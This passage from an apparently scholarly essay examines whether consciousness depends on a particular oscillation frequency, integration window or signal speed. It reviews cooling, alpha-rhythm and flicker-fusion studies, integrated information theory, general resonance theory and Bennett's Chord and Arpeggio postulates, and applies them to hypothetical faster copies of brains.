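Cooling seems to be a more direct way to change the brain's speed, since most chemical processes in the brain slow down in the cold. In *Cooling of Medial Septum Reveals Theta Phase Lag Coordination of Hippocampal Cell Assemblies* (2020), Petersen and Buzsáki cooled a small structure that helps to pace the hippocampal theta rhythm in rats as they ran through a maze. Theta became slower and weaker, and the rats made more mistakes. Hippocampal cells still fired in the same places in the maze, and at the same phases of the theta cycle as the rat moved through those places, so they kept their order of firing within each cycle even though the cycles were longer. The rats were plainly awake throughout, so waking behaviour can continue during at least a modest slowing of theta, but the experiment studied memory and navigation and gives no evidence of what the rats experienced.

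In people, cold affects the whole brain. Clinicians generally expect consciousness to be impaired at body temperatures between 32 and 28 °C, and lost below that. If gamma slowed by half for every 10 degrees of cooling, as many biological processes do, a 40 Hz rhythm would run at about 28 Hz at 32 °C. Recordings of such a rhythm in someone who was still fully awake would count against a strict lower limit of 30 Hz. But cold does more than slow the brain. Stecker and colleagues (2001) followed the EEG of anaesthetised patients as surgeons cooled them before stopping their circulation, and the signal went silent at about 18 °C on average. A brain that had only slowed down would still have produced a signal. The crab's stomach rhythm showed the same difficulty on a small scale, because warming changed some currents much more than others.

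### Why the evidence cannot decide

An experiment might find consciousness whenever distant areas locked at 40 Hz and never when they locked at 1 Hz. A conduction delay of 5 milliseconds takes up a fifth of a cycle at 40 Hz but only a two-hundredth at 1 Hz. Supporters of the frequency view could therefore attribute the result to the difference in hertz, while supporters of the structure-only view could attribute it to the difference in the fraction of a cycle. More data of this kind would not separate the two explanations, because the fraction changes in proportion to the frequency when the delay is fixed.

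The same applies to membranes, synapses and every other process that has its own duration. Drugs, masks and electrical pulses change the brain's rhythms without changing most of these durations. Anaesthetics do change one, the time inhibition takes to fade, but this makes matters worse because it alters the ratio of that time to all the others. Cooling changes many durations, but by different amounts.

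Telling the two views apart would require changing the frequency while keeping all the ratios the same, which means speeding up or slowing down a whole brain uniformly. Nobody has done this to any animal. Even a factor of two would be informative in principle, since it would move a 40 Hz rhythm to 80 or 20 Hz, and 20 Hz is outside the gamma band. But an animal with a brain running at half speed would still live in a world running at normal speed, and that mismatch might explain any odd behaviour. Slowing its surroundings as well would remove the mismatch, but its behaviour would then fit both views, as the testimony of Papineau's silicon double does.

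## Integration windows: how long a conscious moment lasts

On the window view, a brain's rhythms could speed up or slow down without loss of consciousness, provided the brain kept combining events over the same period. Psychologists and neuroscientists have estimated this period at anywhere from about 30 milliseconds to several seconds, partly because they measured different things.

### Window, cycle, delay and felt present

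An integration window is the period within which the brain combines events into one conscious moment. If a red disk flashes up and a green one immediately replaces it, the two colours fall within one window and people see a single yellow disk, as Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) describe in *Time Slices*.

An integration window need not match the period of a rhythm. It might span one 40 Hz cycle or ten, or be unrelated to rhythms. The window is also distinct from the delay before awareness. *An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* reports that the physiologist Benjamin Libet put this delay at about 500 milliseconds, but a long delay doesn't imply a long window. For example, a television broadcast can reach viewers ten seconds late and still show 25 separate pictures a second.

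The felt length of the present, which philosophers call the specious present, is a separate matter, with estimates ranging from half a second to 7 seconds. *Physical Time Within Human Time* gives the example of the four notes that open Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which listeners experience as a single event in the present. The notes don't fuse as the disks do, because listeners still hear them in order.

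Temporal resolution is the shortest gap at which people can tell two events apart. Two disks that appear within about 40 milliseconds of each other look simultaneous, and some researchers concluded that a percept must last at least 40 milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues reject this inference, arguing that the experiment measures how finely unconscious processing can separate events, not how long the resulting percept lasts.

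### Estimates from milliseconds to seconds

The psychologist Ernst Pöppel proposed two integration windows. The shorter lasts about 30 milliseconds, and within it people can't reliably tell which of two events came first. The longer lasts about three seconds and holds successive events together as the present. *In the jungle of time* cites evidence for the longer window from the rhythm of spontaneous speech, the length of deliberate movements and experiments in which people move in time with a beat. *Tracking Visual Events in Time in the Absence of Time Perception* calls the short windows "functional" and the long ones "subjective". It also describes a proposal that the short windows overlap inside the long ones, which would explain why time feels continuous.

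The neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed three timescales in 1999. Elementary events take 10 to 100 milliseconds, the brain integrates them over a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and narrative and memory operate at around ten seconds. He linked the middle scale to the time that scattered groups of neurons need to synchronize. A synchrony theorist who follows him has a reason to expect an integration window, but no reason to expect it to last a particular number of seconds. In a copy of the brain that ran uniformly faster, neurons would synchronize sooner and the window would be proportionally shorter.

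The table lists some common estimates and the number of 40 Hz cycles that would fit into each. The figures for clicks, taps and flashes come from Herzog and colleagues, and those for masking and apparent motion from *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*.

| What researchers measured | Length | Cycles at 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed to hear two clicks | 1–3 ms | About 0.1 |
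| Gap needed to feel two taps | About 10 ms | 0.4 |
| Gap needed to see two flashes | About 25 ms | 1 |
| "Psychological moment" in which events seem simultaneous | 50–60 ms | 2–2.4 |
| Masking and integration of motion | 100–150 ms | 4–6 |
| Apparent motion and lapses of attention after a target | About 300 ms | 12 |
| Subjective present | 2–3 s | 80–120 |

Anyone who holds that consciousness requires a window of fixed duration has to choose one of the durations in the table. The first three rows give temporal resolutions, not the length of a moment, so the remaining candidates range from 50 milliseconds to 3 seconds. Even the 50–60 millisecond moment is less unified than it seems. Elliott and Giersch (2016), in *What Happens in a Moment*, report evidence that the brain processes some events within it one after another, although people experience them as simultaneous. *From the origins to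 the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* gives a range instead of a single figure, with 100 to 450 milliseconds between successive conscious states.

### Whether percepts arrive one at a time

Some of the longest estimates for a single percept come from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne. In one experiment, people saw two verniers, pairs of vertical bars in which one bar sits slightly to the left or right of the other. The two verniers had opposite offsets and appeared in the same place within 60 milliseconds, so people perceived a single fused vernier. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex up to 400 milliseconds after the verniers could still change which offset dominated the percept. Herzog and colleagues infer that the brain was still combining the verniers at that point, so the conscious percept can't have occurred earlier.

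They also cite an illusion called colour phi. When a disk of one colour disappears and a disk of another colour appears nearby, people see one disk that moves and changes colour halfway. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second disk appears, so it must construct the halfway change afterwards.

Herzog and colleagues explain both results with a two-stage model. Unconscious processing tracks the stimulus almost continuously and labels its features, including its duration. When this processing settles into a stable state, all the features become conscious at once. A green line shown for 50 milliseconds reaches consciousness with the labels "green" and "50 ms", but the percept itself need not last 50 milliseconds. They compare this to a digital watch, which counts fast vibrations of a crystal but changes its display once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain would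 update at irregular intervals, because processing takes longer to settle for complicated scenes.

The two stages allow for fine temporal resolution even though percepts are slow. People can see apparent motion between stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, a gap that a camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would usually miss.

In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) looked for the two stages in the EEG. Participants watched a stream of lines spreading outwards from a central line. If one line had an offset, the whole stream seemed to have it. If two lines had opposite offsets, people could report them separately only when the lines were more than about 290 to 450 milliseconds apart, depending on the person and the conditions. The EEG nevertheless carried information about when each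 offset had appeared. It first showed a pattern centred on the back of the head, then switched to one further forward, over the parietal cortex. Menétrey and colleagues take the switch to mark the change from unconscious encoding to the integrated percept.

When a single offset appeared at 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds, the switch came at about 360, 460 or 570 milliseconds respectively, so the delay was about the same each time. That looks more like a processing delay than the end of a frame that opened with the first line of the stream. The later pattern also accompanied participants' reports, so some of it may reflect the decision about which button to press.

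Tomer Fekete and colleagues (*In the interest of saving time*, 2018) argue that such data are compatible with continuous perception, because a continuous system can combine events through a sliding window, in which what is perceived at each instant depends on the preceding stretch of input. They also argue, partly from imaging in awake monkeys, that cortical activity changes too gradually to update experience in separate steps as fast as would be needed. And if experience depends on brain activity, which changes smoothly, they see no reason to expect experience to jump.

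Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that simple sliding windows can't explain apparent motion. Herzog and colleagues had raised a similar objection about the verniers. With a sliding window, people should see the first offset, then a mixture, then the second offset, but they see one unchanging vernier. The argument from dependence requires only that experience never changes without some change in the brain. The brain may change without any change in experience, just as a watch's crystal vibrates while its display stays the same.

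The reply about sliding windows is less decisive than it seems. People might briefly experience the first offset and then forget it completely, and their reports would be the same. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne raised this possibility about colour phi in 1992, and argued that nothing could distinguish a late experience from an early one that the brain had rewritten. Herzog and colleagues themselves say that experiments can't determine what, if anything, people perceive during integration. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes the psychologist Peter White, who doubts that anyone knows what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames.

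The window view doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, since a sliding window has a length, as a discrete frame does. But if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the 400 milliseconds might be how long the brain has to revise its record of an experience, and the window for the experience itself could be much shorter.

### One alpha cycle as one frame

A cycle of the alpha rhythm lasts roughly a tenth of a second, close to the length of several perceptual integration windows, and some researchers suggest that each cycle is one perceptual frame. If so, people with faster alpha rhythms should be able to perceive two separate events where people with slower rhythms perceive one.

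Suppose that frames of length *T* follow one another without gaps, and that two flashes begin a time *s* apart, where *s* is shorter than *T*. If the flashes arrive at a random point in the cycle, the probability that they begin in different frames is

*P* = *s*/*T* = *s* × *f*,

where *f* is the alpha frequency. For flashes that start 70 milliseconds apart, this gives 63% for someone with alpha at 9 Hz and about 80% for someone with alpha at 11.5 Hz.

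Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, tested the prediction in 20 people. On each trial, participants saw either two 40-millisecond flashes separated by 10 to 50 milliseconds or one flash of the same total duration, so they couldn't use duration to tell the two apart. People with faster alpha needed shorter gaps to see two flashes. The correlation between alpha frequency and the gap needed was about −0.50 when alpha was measured with eyes closed and −0.61 when it was measured just before the flashes. Within the same person, alpha was also slightly faster before correct answers than before mistakes.

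That last result is hard to explain with the simple frame model. Samaha and Postle compare its size to frequency changes of about 0.04 Hz in earlier work, and by the formula a change of 0.04 Hz would alter the chance of separating the flashes by only 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that the EEG mixes activity from neurons involved in the task with activity from other neurons, which would make the relevant change look smaller than it was. They also couldn't tell whether the two flashes had fused or people had missed one, since the flashes were identical. A missed flash would be evidence of a moment of poor sensitivity, not of how long a conscious moment lasts.

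Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two. They found no effect of alpha frequency on how well people told one flash from two, or on their bias towards either answer. This was true both when they compared different people and when they compared different moments in the same person.

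*Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, a meta-analysis by Samaha and Romei, supports the original finding. They combined 27 visual or audiovisual experiments and estimated the correlation at 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.53. When they averaged the results within each experiment, all 27 were in the predicted direction, including Buergers and Noppeney's. Their power calculation suggests that a study needs between 33 and 65 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. Buergers and Noppeney's study had too few participants by that standard, as did Samaha and Postle's.

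The meta-analysis has weaknesses of its own. Samaha and Romei had each worked on some of the experiments they combined, they did not keep a full record of the studies they screened, and a few of the published effects are larger than expected, which could indicate publication bias. They calculate that 252 unpublished studies with an average correlation of zero would be needed to make the effect negligible. When they counted all 75 correlations separately, 27 of which came from Buergers and Noppeney, the estimate fell to 0.31. The review *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* describes the evidence as contentious and many of the study designs as ambiguous. *The Influence of Alpha Frequency on Temporal Binding across the Senses* (2024), which takes Buergers and Noppeney's side in replying to the papers their study prompted, calls for a clearer statement of what the hypothesis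 covers.

Stimulation experiments try to change alpha directly. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, used an illusion in which two beeps make one flash look like two. In people with longer alpha cycles, the illusion worked with a longer interval between the beeps. Weak alternating current above a person's own alpha frequency shortened that interval, and current below it lengthened the interval. Santoni, Di Dona and colleagues (2025), in *Bifocal alpha-band tACS modulates temporal sampling in visual perception*, applied such currents to 30 people. Stimulation 2 Hz above a person's alpha frequency made them better at detecting two flashes, and stimulation 2 Hz below it made them worse, but only for flashes on the right side of the screen. Alpha frequency had not shifted when measured after stimulation. The researchers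 didn't analyse the EEG during stimulation, so they can't show that the current changed the rhythm during the task.

Other recent studies suggest that the role of alpha frequency is broader, or narrower, than the frame hypothesis implies. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia on a masking task with intervals longer than an alpha cycle. Alpha frequency was still related to performance, even though events that far apart should fall in different frames for everybody. *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (2026) links alpha frequency to judgements of duration, and *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) links it to the window in which people combine signals about their own bodies. A faster alpha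 rhythm might be associated with more efficient processing in general.

Motion illusions provide a further test. People tend to see a moving object ahead of a flash that is actually aligned with it. Schneider (2018), in *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions*, explains several such errors with a single assumption, that vision registers a moving object only at its final position in each moment of 100 to 150 milliseconds. If those moments were alpha cycles, the illusions should be stronger in people with slower alpha. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position Illusions* (2025) reports no evidence that people's alpha frequency at rest underlies these illusions.

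Together, the studies make some link between alpha frequency and temporal resolution likely. But a correlation of 0.46 means that alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. Even allowing for noisy measurements, this is modest support for the idea that each alpha cycle is a frame.

### Flicker fusion and other animals

A flickering light looks steady if it flickers fast enough. The frequency at which this happens, called the critical flicker fusion threshold, is around 60 Hz for people in good conditions and differs greatly between species. In 2013 Kevin Healy and colleagues compared 34 vertebrates and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have higher thresholds. The leatherback turtle's was about 15 Hz. A later study found thresholds of up to 146 Hz in pied flycatchers, small birds that catch insects in flight.

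If turtles, people and flycatchers are all conscious, consciousness does not require a particular flicker threshold. Differences among people support the same conclusion without assuming anything about animal minds. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, found a gap of roughly 30 Hz between the lowest and highest thresholds in a group of healthy people. Thresholds also fall in hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, and doctors use them to grade its severity. Patients who can say when a light stops flickering are conscious, even if their thresholds are low. Samaha and Romei cite three studies in which patients and healthy people with lower thresholds also tended to have slower alpha rhythms.

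The flicker threshold measures how fast a visual system can follow changes in light, and much of the limit lies in the eye. The difference in thresholds therefore doesn't show that the flycatcher's conscious moments are a tenth as long as the turtle's. The threshold also depends on the brightness and size of the light. Some animal thresholds come from electrical recordings of the retina, which may respond to flicker that the animal doesn't see.

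Human vision can integrate information over a much longer period than the shortest interval it can resolve. At a flicker threshold of 60 Hz, each cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, but people can combine offsets in a stream of lines across 400 milliseconds, about 24 times as long. If the ratio were the same in other species, the integration window would be about 160 milliseconds in a flycatcher and 1.6 seconds in a leatherback turtle. The ratio might differ, though, and testing it would require experiments on fusion in those animals. Flicker thresholds are also evidence against treating alpha cycles as simple snapshots, because people can see a 40 Hz light flicker even though it flashes about four times in each alpha cycle.

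There is better evidence from humans that integration windows can vary while consciousness remains. Their time limit for fusing offsets ranged from 290 to 450 milliseconds. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a particular duration can accommodate this by requiring a range instead. It is harder to say how wide that range should be, because everyone tested so far has had a brain made of the same kinds of cells.

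### Milliseconds or internal steps

The window view can require a conscious moment to last a certain number of milliseconds (the duration form) or a certain number of the system's own steps, such as cycles of its rhythm (the step form).

In a human brain the two forms can agree exactly. Suppose a conscious moment lasts 250 milliseconds and the relevant rhythm runs at 40 Hz. The number of cycles is

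0.25 s × 40 Hz = 10.

In a copy running ten million times faster, the rhythm is at 400 MHz and ten cycles last

10 ÷ 400,000,000 Hz = 25 nanoseconds.

| | Brain | Faster copy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 40 Hz | 400 MHz |
| Cycles in the window | 10 | 10 |
| Length of the window | 250 ms | 25 ns |
| Meets a requirement of 250 ms? | Yes | No |
| Meets a requirement of 10 cycles? | Yes | Yes |

Only the duration form excludes the copy. The step form is close to the structure-only view, because uniform rescaling never changes the number of steps. But the step form also requires a minimum number of steps, so it could exclude a system that locked for only one or two cycles at any speed.

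Alpha studies help test whether an integration window lasts one alpha cycle or a fixed time, though only within a narrow range of speeds. A one-cycle window should shrink from 118 to 87 milliseconds as alpha rises from 8.5 to 11.5 Hz, while a fixed window should not change. The correlation that Samaha and Romei report slightly favours a window that shrinks as alpha speeds up. So does the idea that a percept becomes conscious when processing settles, since a faster network would settle sooner. But both kinds of evidence come from brains in which many other durations, such as the membrane time constant, hardly vary.

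One difficulty with the step form is deciding what counts as a step. A 250-millisecond window contains ten cycles of 40 Hz gamma but only two and a half cycles of 10 Hz alpha. A uniform copy preserves both numbers, so it doesn't matter which rhythm defines the step. For a chip with gamma-like oscillations and nothing resembling alpha, the answer could depend entirely on which rhythm is chosen.

Defenders of the duration form must explain why 25 nanoseconds would be too short when the same integration takes place. They might argue that a conscious moment seems to have some length, and that one lasting 25 nanoseconds is hard to imagine. In Herzog and colleagues' model, however, the length that someone experiences is a label, and the copy would attach the same labels to the corresponding events. An experience could then feel much longer or shorter than it is, which matters for the welfare of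 any such system. A defender could reply that an experience has to unfold in time for as long as it seems to. That is a substantive theory of experience, and it is hard to reconcile with colour phi, in which people experience events in an order in which they never occurred.

### A timescale chosen by the system itself

A theory could avoid both a fixed duration and an arbitrary choice of step by including a rule for determining the right timescale for each system. Integrated information theory has such a rule, which shows how a timescale can be essential to a theory without being fixed in advance. It is not a synchrony theory, however, because none of its claims concern phases.

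The theory measures integrated information, written φ, by how much a system's causal influence on itself would change if the system were divided into independent parts. This depends on the length of the interval considered. Over 1 millisecond, two brain areas with a conduction delay of 5 milliseconds can't affect each other, so dividing them changes nothing. Over ten seconds, noise and new input may have erased the effect of the starting state. Integration should be greatest somewhere in between. According to the theory's exclusion principle, a system is conscious only at the timescale where φ is greatest. Winters (2021), in *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape*, similarly summarises the theory as limiting consciousness to the activity with the greatest causal integration over a discrete timeframe.

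Calculating φ is laborious even for small systems, but a simpler measure shows the principle. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Tractatus de Conscientia*, a sketch of a theory of consciousness, insist that any measure of a system's unity must state its timescale. They define a surplus of the whole over its parts:

*C*(Δ) = *I*(*S*ₜ; *S*ₜ₊Δ) − Σᵢ *I*(*S*ⁱₜ; *S*ⁱₜ₊Δ).

Here *S* is the state of the whole system, *S*ⁱ is the state of part *i*, and Δ is the interval between two observations. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the earlier state provides about the later one.

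Suppose two switches start in random positions, and at every step each copies the other's previous position, with a one-in-ten chance of error. After one step, knowing a switch's old position doesn't help predict its new one, but knowing both old positions helps a lot in predicting both new ones. After two steps, each position has been copied back to the switch where it began, so the switches considered separately carry all the information and the surplus is zero.

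| Interval | If a step takes 5 ms | If a step takes 0.5 ns | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5 ms | 0.5 ns | 1.06 bits |
| Two steps | 10 ms | 1 ns | 0 bits |
| Three steps | 15 ms | 1.5 ns | 0.40 bits |

The surplus is greatest at one step for both pairs of switches. The same reasoning applies to φ, which depends on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. If system B is a copy of system A running *c* times faster, then

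φ_B(τ) = φ_A(*c*τ)

for every interval τ. If φ peaks at 100 milliseconds in a brain, it peaks at 10 nanoseconds in a physical copy running ten million times faster, and the peak is just as high. On this theory the copy is as conscious as the original.

The theory also separates the length of a moment from the feeling of time passing. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) defines an experience as the shortest snapshot, and locates the feeling of flow inside it. It attributes this feeling to directed connections between units, perhaps like those in the auditory cortex, where causes and effects point in opposite directions along a line. Someone hearing a melody would experience the last few notes, in order, within a single snapshot. A snapshot lasting 10 nanoseconds could therefore contain the same felt flow as one lasting 100 milliseconds.

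One practical objection is that finding φ requires searching through the ways of dividing a system, and a system of 300 units can be split in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways. Researchers would have to repeat the search for each candidate timescale. Nobody can yet calculate from the theory whether the human timescale is nearer 30 or 300 milliseconds, so the rule can't yet be checked against the estimates from perception.

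Another problem comes from choosing the timescale where φ is greatest. If φ were almost equal at 30 and 300 milliseconds, a tiny change in one synapse could move the peak from one to the other and change the length of a conscious moment tenfold. Winters prefers to let several timescales count at once. On his theory, the contents of consciousness are groups of neurons with a high level of temporally integrated causality inside a larger system with a lower level. He defines that level as the amount of causal influence divided by the time it takes, so a copy of the system running ten million times faster would score ten million times higher. But consciousness in his theory depends on some groups scoring higher than the system around them, and those comparisons would not change.

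Doerig and colleagues raised a broader objection, the unfolding argument. Any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Under integrated information theory, the first is conscious and the second is not, although no behavioural test could tell them apart. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, trace part of this dispute to the assumption that time comes in discrete steps, with an input at one moment and an output at a later one. If the objection succeeds, it undermines all the theory's inferences from causal structure, including its choice of timescale.

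The rule also implies that almost everything has a timescale. The two switches have one, and because each affects the other, the theory implies that they have a minimal experience lasting a single step. Many critics find this absurd when a step lasts 5 milliseconds, and it is no more plausible when a step lasts half a nanosecond.

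## Signal speed and the size of a synchronised system

The faster a system oscillates, the less distance a signal can cover during one cycle. If the parts of a conscious system have to influence one another within a cycle, frequency limits how large that system can be. The relevant distance is

distance per cycle = *v*/*f*,

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *f* is the frequency. At 10 metres per second, a signal covers 25 centimetres during one cycle at 40 Hz, which is more than the length of a human brain. During one cycle at 400 MHz, it would cover only 25 nanometres, about three times the thickness of a cell membrane.

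### General resonance theory

Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, make this distance part of a theory of consciousness. They start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has some rudimentary experience. Panpsychists avoid having to explain how experience arises from matter that has none, but they still have to explain how the tiny experiences of atoms or cells could add up to the experience of a person. Philosophers call this the combination problem. William James argued in 1890 that a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred separate feelings, and that a hundred-and-first belonging to the whole group would be an entirely new fact.

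In their general resonance theory, Hunt and Schooler assume that all physical things oscillate, and that neighbouring things synchronise if the coupling between them is strong enough. According to their shared resonance conjecture, simple conscious things combine into a more complex one when they oscillate at the same frequency, because this sharply increases the speed and bandwidth of the exchange between them. A pile of sand has no such exchange, so Hunt and Schooler regard it as a mere collection of very simple experiences. On their account, a region of gamma synchrony in the brain moves as neurons join and leave it, and the person's consciousness changes with it. The neurons keep their own rudimentary experiences throughout.

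Their boundary conjecture is that the size of a conscious entity depends on the velocity and frequency of the oscillations that connect its parts. They list the distance a signal travels per cycle for several kinds of mammalian brain activity and treat this distance as a limit on the entity's size.

| Activity | Speed | Frequency | Distance per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma waves, human brain | 10 m/s | 40 Hz | 25 cm |
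| Theta waves, human brain | 3 m/s | 5 Hz | 60 cm |
| Beta waves, human brain | 0.23 m/s | 25 Hz | 0.92 cm |
| Activity spread by weak electric fields | 0.1 m/s | Under 1 Hz | About 10 cm |
| Ripples through direct electrical connections between cells, mouse brain | 0.016 m/s | 200 Hz | 0.08 mm |

Hunt and Schooler also include vibrations at 613 terahertz in tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, and give the distance per cycle as 0.0049 metres. That figure is ten thousand times too large, because light travels at 3 × 10⁸ metres per second and covers only about 0.49 micrometres in one cycle at 6.13 × 10¹⁴ Hz. They list the speed as possibly greater than that of light, but it would have to be ten thousand times greater to cover 0.0049 metres per cycle. In one cycle, light crosses only about a twentieth of a cell body 10 micrometres wide, so by the theory's own measure these vibrations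 could not unify even a single neuron.

A follow-up paper, *The Slowest Shared Resonance* (Young, Hunt and Ericson, 2022), proposes that the slowest frequency the parts share sets the boundary, and that this frequency should fall as the distance between them grows. It compares the rhythms that link the brain to the stomach (0.05 Hz), the heart (0.1 Hz) and the eyes (3–4 Hz). The order fits the prediction, but three organs are a small sample, and they differ in much more than distance. The stomach's rhythm comes from pacemaker cells in its own wall and might well be the same if the stomach were next to the brain. The spinal cord is harder to reconcile with the prediction. The neurons that control a forearm muscle are in the neck, no closer to the motor cortex than the eyes are, yet they cohere with it in the beta and gamma bands, which are well above 3–4 Hz.

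Young and colleagues explain the prediction by saying that lower-frequency waves travel faster. This conflicts with Hunt and Schooler's table, in which theta waves travel more slowly than the higher-frequency gamma waves. The prediction doesn't depend on this claim, because a longer cycle gives a signal more time to travel, whatever its speed.

Distance per cycle is also a very permissive test. *From Micro to Macro* (Young, Robbins and Shelat, 2022) extends the theory to groups of people who synchronise with a shared rhythm, such as speech at 3–8 syllables per second, though it describes group consciousness as speculation. Sound travels about 68 metres in one cycle at 5 Hz, so a whole lecture theatre would fit within the limit.

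### Which speed counts

The brain-wave speeds in the table are those of travelling waves, in which neighbouring sites peak one after another. The speed of such a wave is the distance between two sites divided by the difference between their peak times, so it would be infinite if the sites peaked together. No signal has to travel at that speed. Suppose two sites 5 centimetres apart oscillate at 40 Hz and one leads by 30 degrees, or 2.1 milliseconds. The wave then appears to move at 24 metres per second. But in Kuramoto's model, a difference in natural frequency can produce the same lead without any signal delay. Halving that difference would roughly halve the lead and double the apparent speed, with no change in the connection between the sites.

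The beta figure depends heavily on this choice. A limit of 0.92 centimetres would prevent beta rhythms from unifying anything much larger than a fingertip, but Gaillard and colleagues found beta locking between distant brain regions when people saw words, presumably because long nerve fibres connect those regions. Hunt and Schooler themselves list fibres that conduct at 80–120 metres per second, and a signal travelling at 100 metres per second covers 4 metres in a beta cycle. If the boundary depends on how far the parts can influence one another, the conduction speed of the fibres between them matters more than the wave's speed.

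Hunt and Schooler suggest that the brain's electric fields also carry some of the exchange. They cite the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that beta and gamma patterns resynchronised over long distances with shorter lags than he thought synapses could explain. However, changes in an electromagnetic field can spread at up to the speed of light, or 7,500 kilometres per cycle at 40 Hz. With signals that fast, distance per cycle could not explain why a person's consciousness doesn't extend beyond the skull. Something else would have to explain it, such as the weakening of the field with distance.

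### Chord and Arpeggio

A different approach begins with what it takes for several things to belong to one conscious moment. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, treats a moment as a set of ingredients, which are physical facts about the system, such as the fact that certain neurons are firing. He contrasts two postulates, which he names after ways of playing notes:

- Chord: a moment is conscious only if there is an instant within the integration window at which every ingredient is present.
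- Arpeggio: a moment is conscious only if each ingredient is present at some instant within the window, but in some conscious moments they are never all present together.

Any set of ingredients that meets the Chord requirement also meets the Arpeggio requirement, since an instant that contains all of them contains each of them. The reverse doesn't hold. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) calls Arpeggio weaker in this sense. But the two postulates can't both be true, because Arpeggio includes the claim that some conscious moments don't meet the Chord requirement. For this reason, Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, deny that Arpeggio is just a weaker version of Chord.

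Whether oscillating neurons meet the Chord requirement depends on their relative phase. Suppose two groups oscillate at 40 Hz and each fires for a quarter of the cycle, or 6.25 milliseconds. If one lags the other by 5 milliseconds, they fire together for 1.25 milliseconds, which is enough for a chord. If they are half a cycle apart, they never fire together, although both fire in every 25-millisecond window. If the frequency rises to 80 Hz and the lag stays at 5 milliseconds, the overlap also disappears, because each group then fires for only 3.1 milliseconds per cycle. Halving the lag to 2.5 milliseconds restores the overlap.

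Bennett favours Chord, partly because Melloni and colleagues found long-distance gamma locking only for words that people saw. He also cites experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the sleeping brain produced a strong response that didn't spread. He accepts that these results don't prove Chord, but they support it less than he suggests. Two areas can lock with a constant lag, so locking doesn't show that everything relevant happens at one instant. The sleep experiments tested whether areas influence one another, not whether they are active together.

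The temporal correlation hypothesis also fits Chord poorly. On this hypothesis, the cells for the red ball and the cells for the green cube fire at different times, although the person sees both objects in one scene. If the ingredients are bursts of firing, they occur one after another rather than together. A defender of Chord could choose ingredients that outlast a burst, such as slower changes in voltage. Bennett proves that if every ingredient persists from its first appearance until the window closes, all of them are present together once the last one appears. Whether a brain satisfies Chord may therefore depend on what counts as an ingredient, which his formal definitions don't settle.

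One clear consequence of Chord is that greater speed can't make up for having too few parts contributing at once. Bennett defines a system's concurrency capacity as the largest number of parts that can contribute at the same instant. A processor that updates one part at a time has a capacity of one, so it can't realise a moment that needs two simultaneous contributions, even if it runs a million times faster.

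### From a time limit to a size limit

In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett adds a second requirement to Chord. Two distant neurons could be in the right states at the same instant by coincidence, so he also requires the ingredients to influence each other. The places that host them must be able to exchange signals in both directions within the window. It follows that

*D* ≤ κ*v*θ,

where *D* is the greatest distance between any two of those places, *v* is the maximum signal speed and θ is the length of the window. The factor κ depends on which pairs have to exchange signals directly.

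To prove this, suppose a round trip between two places takes no longer than θ. The signal then takes no longer than θ/2 in at least one direction, so the places are at most *v*θ/2 apart. If every place can reach every other in at most *h* such links, the two furthest apart are separated by at most *h* × *v*θ/2, so κ = *h*/2. This makes κ 1/2 when every place exchanges signals directly with every other (*h* = 1), and 1 when they all exchange signals through a central hub (*h* = 2).

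The proof does not depend on the requirement that all the ingredients be present at one instant. Someone who rejects that requirement but thinks unity needs two-way exchange within the window must therefore accept the same limit on size.

The limit becomes weak when signals pass through many links. In a chain of 101 places that each exchange signals only with their neighbours, *h* is 100 and κ is 50. With a 25-millisecond window and signals travelling at 10 metres per second, the chain could be 12.5 metres long. A signal would take 50 windows, or 1.25 seconds, to cross it, and it is hard to see why the two ends should belong to the same moment. The limit is informative only if there is a reason to require a hub, direct exchange between all the parts, or at least a small number of links.

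Bennett also simulated places arranged in a circle, with random delays added to their signals. The chance that every exchange finished in time dropped steeply near the sizes the formula predicts. The simulation counted a moment as unified only if the exchanges finished in time, so it shows how sharp the limit is but provides no evidence that the limit applies to consciousness.

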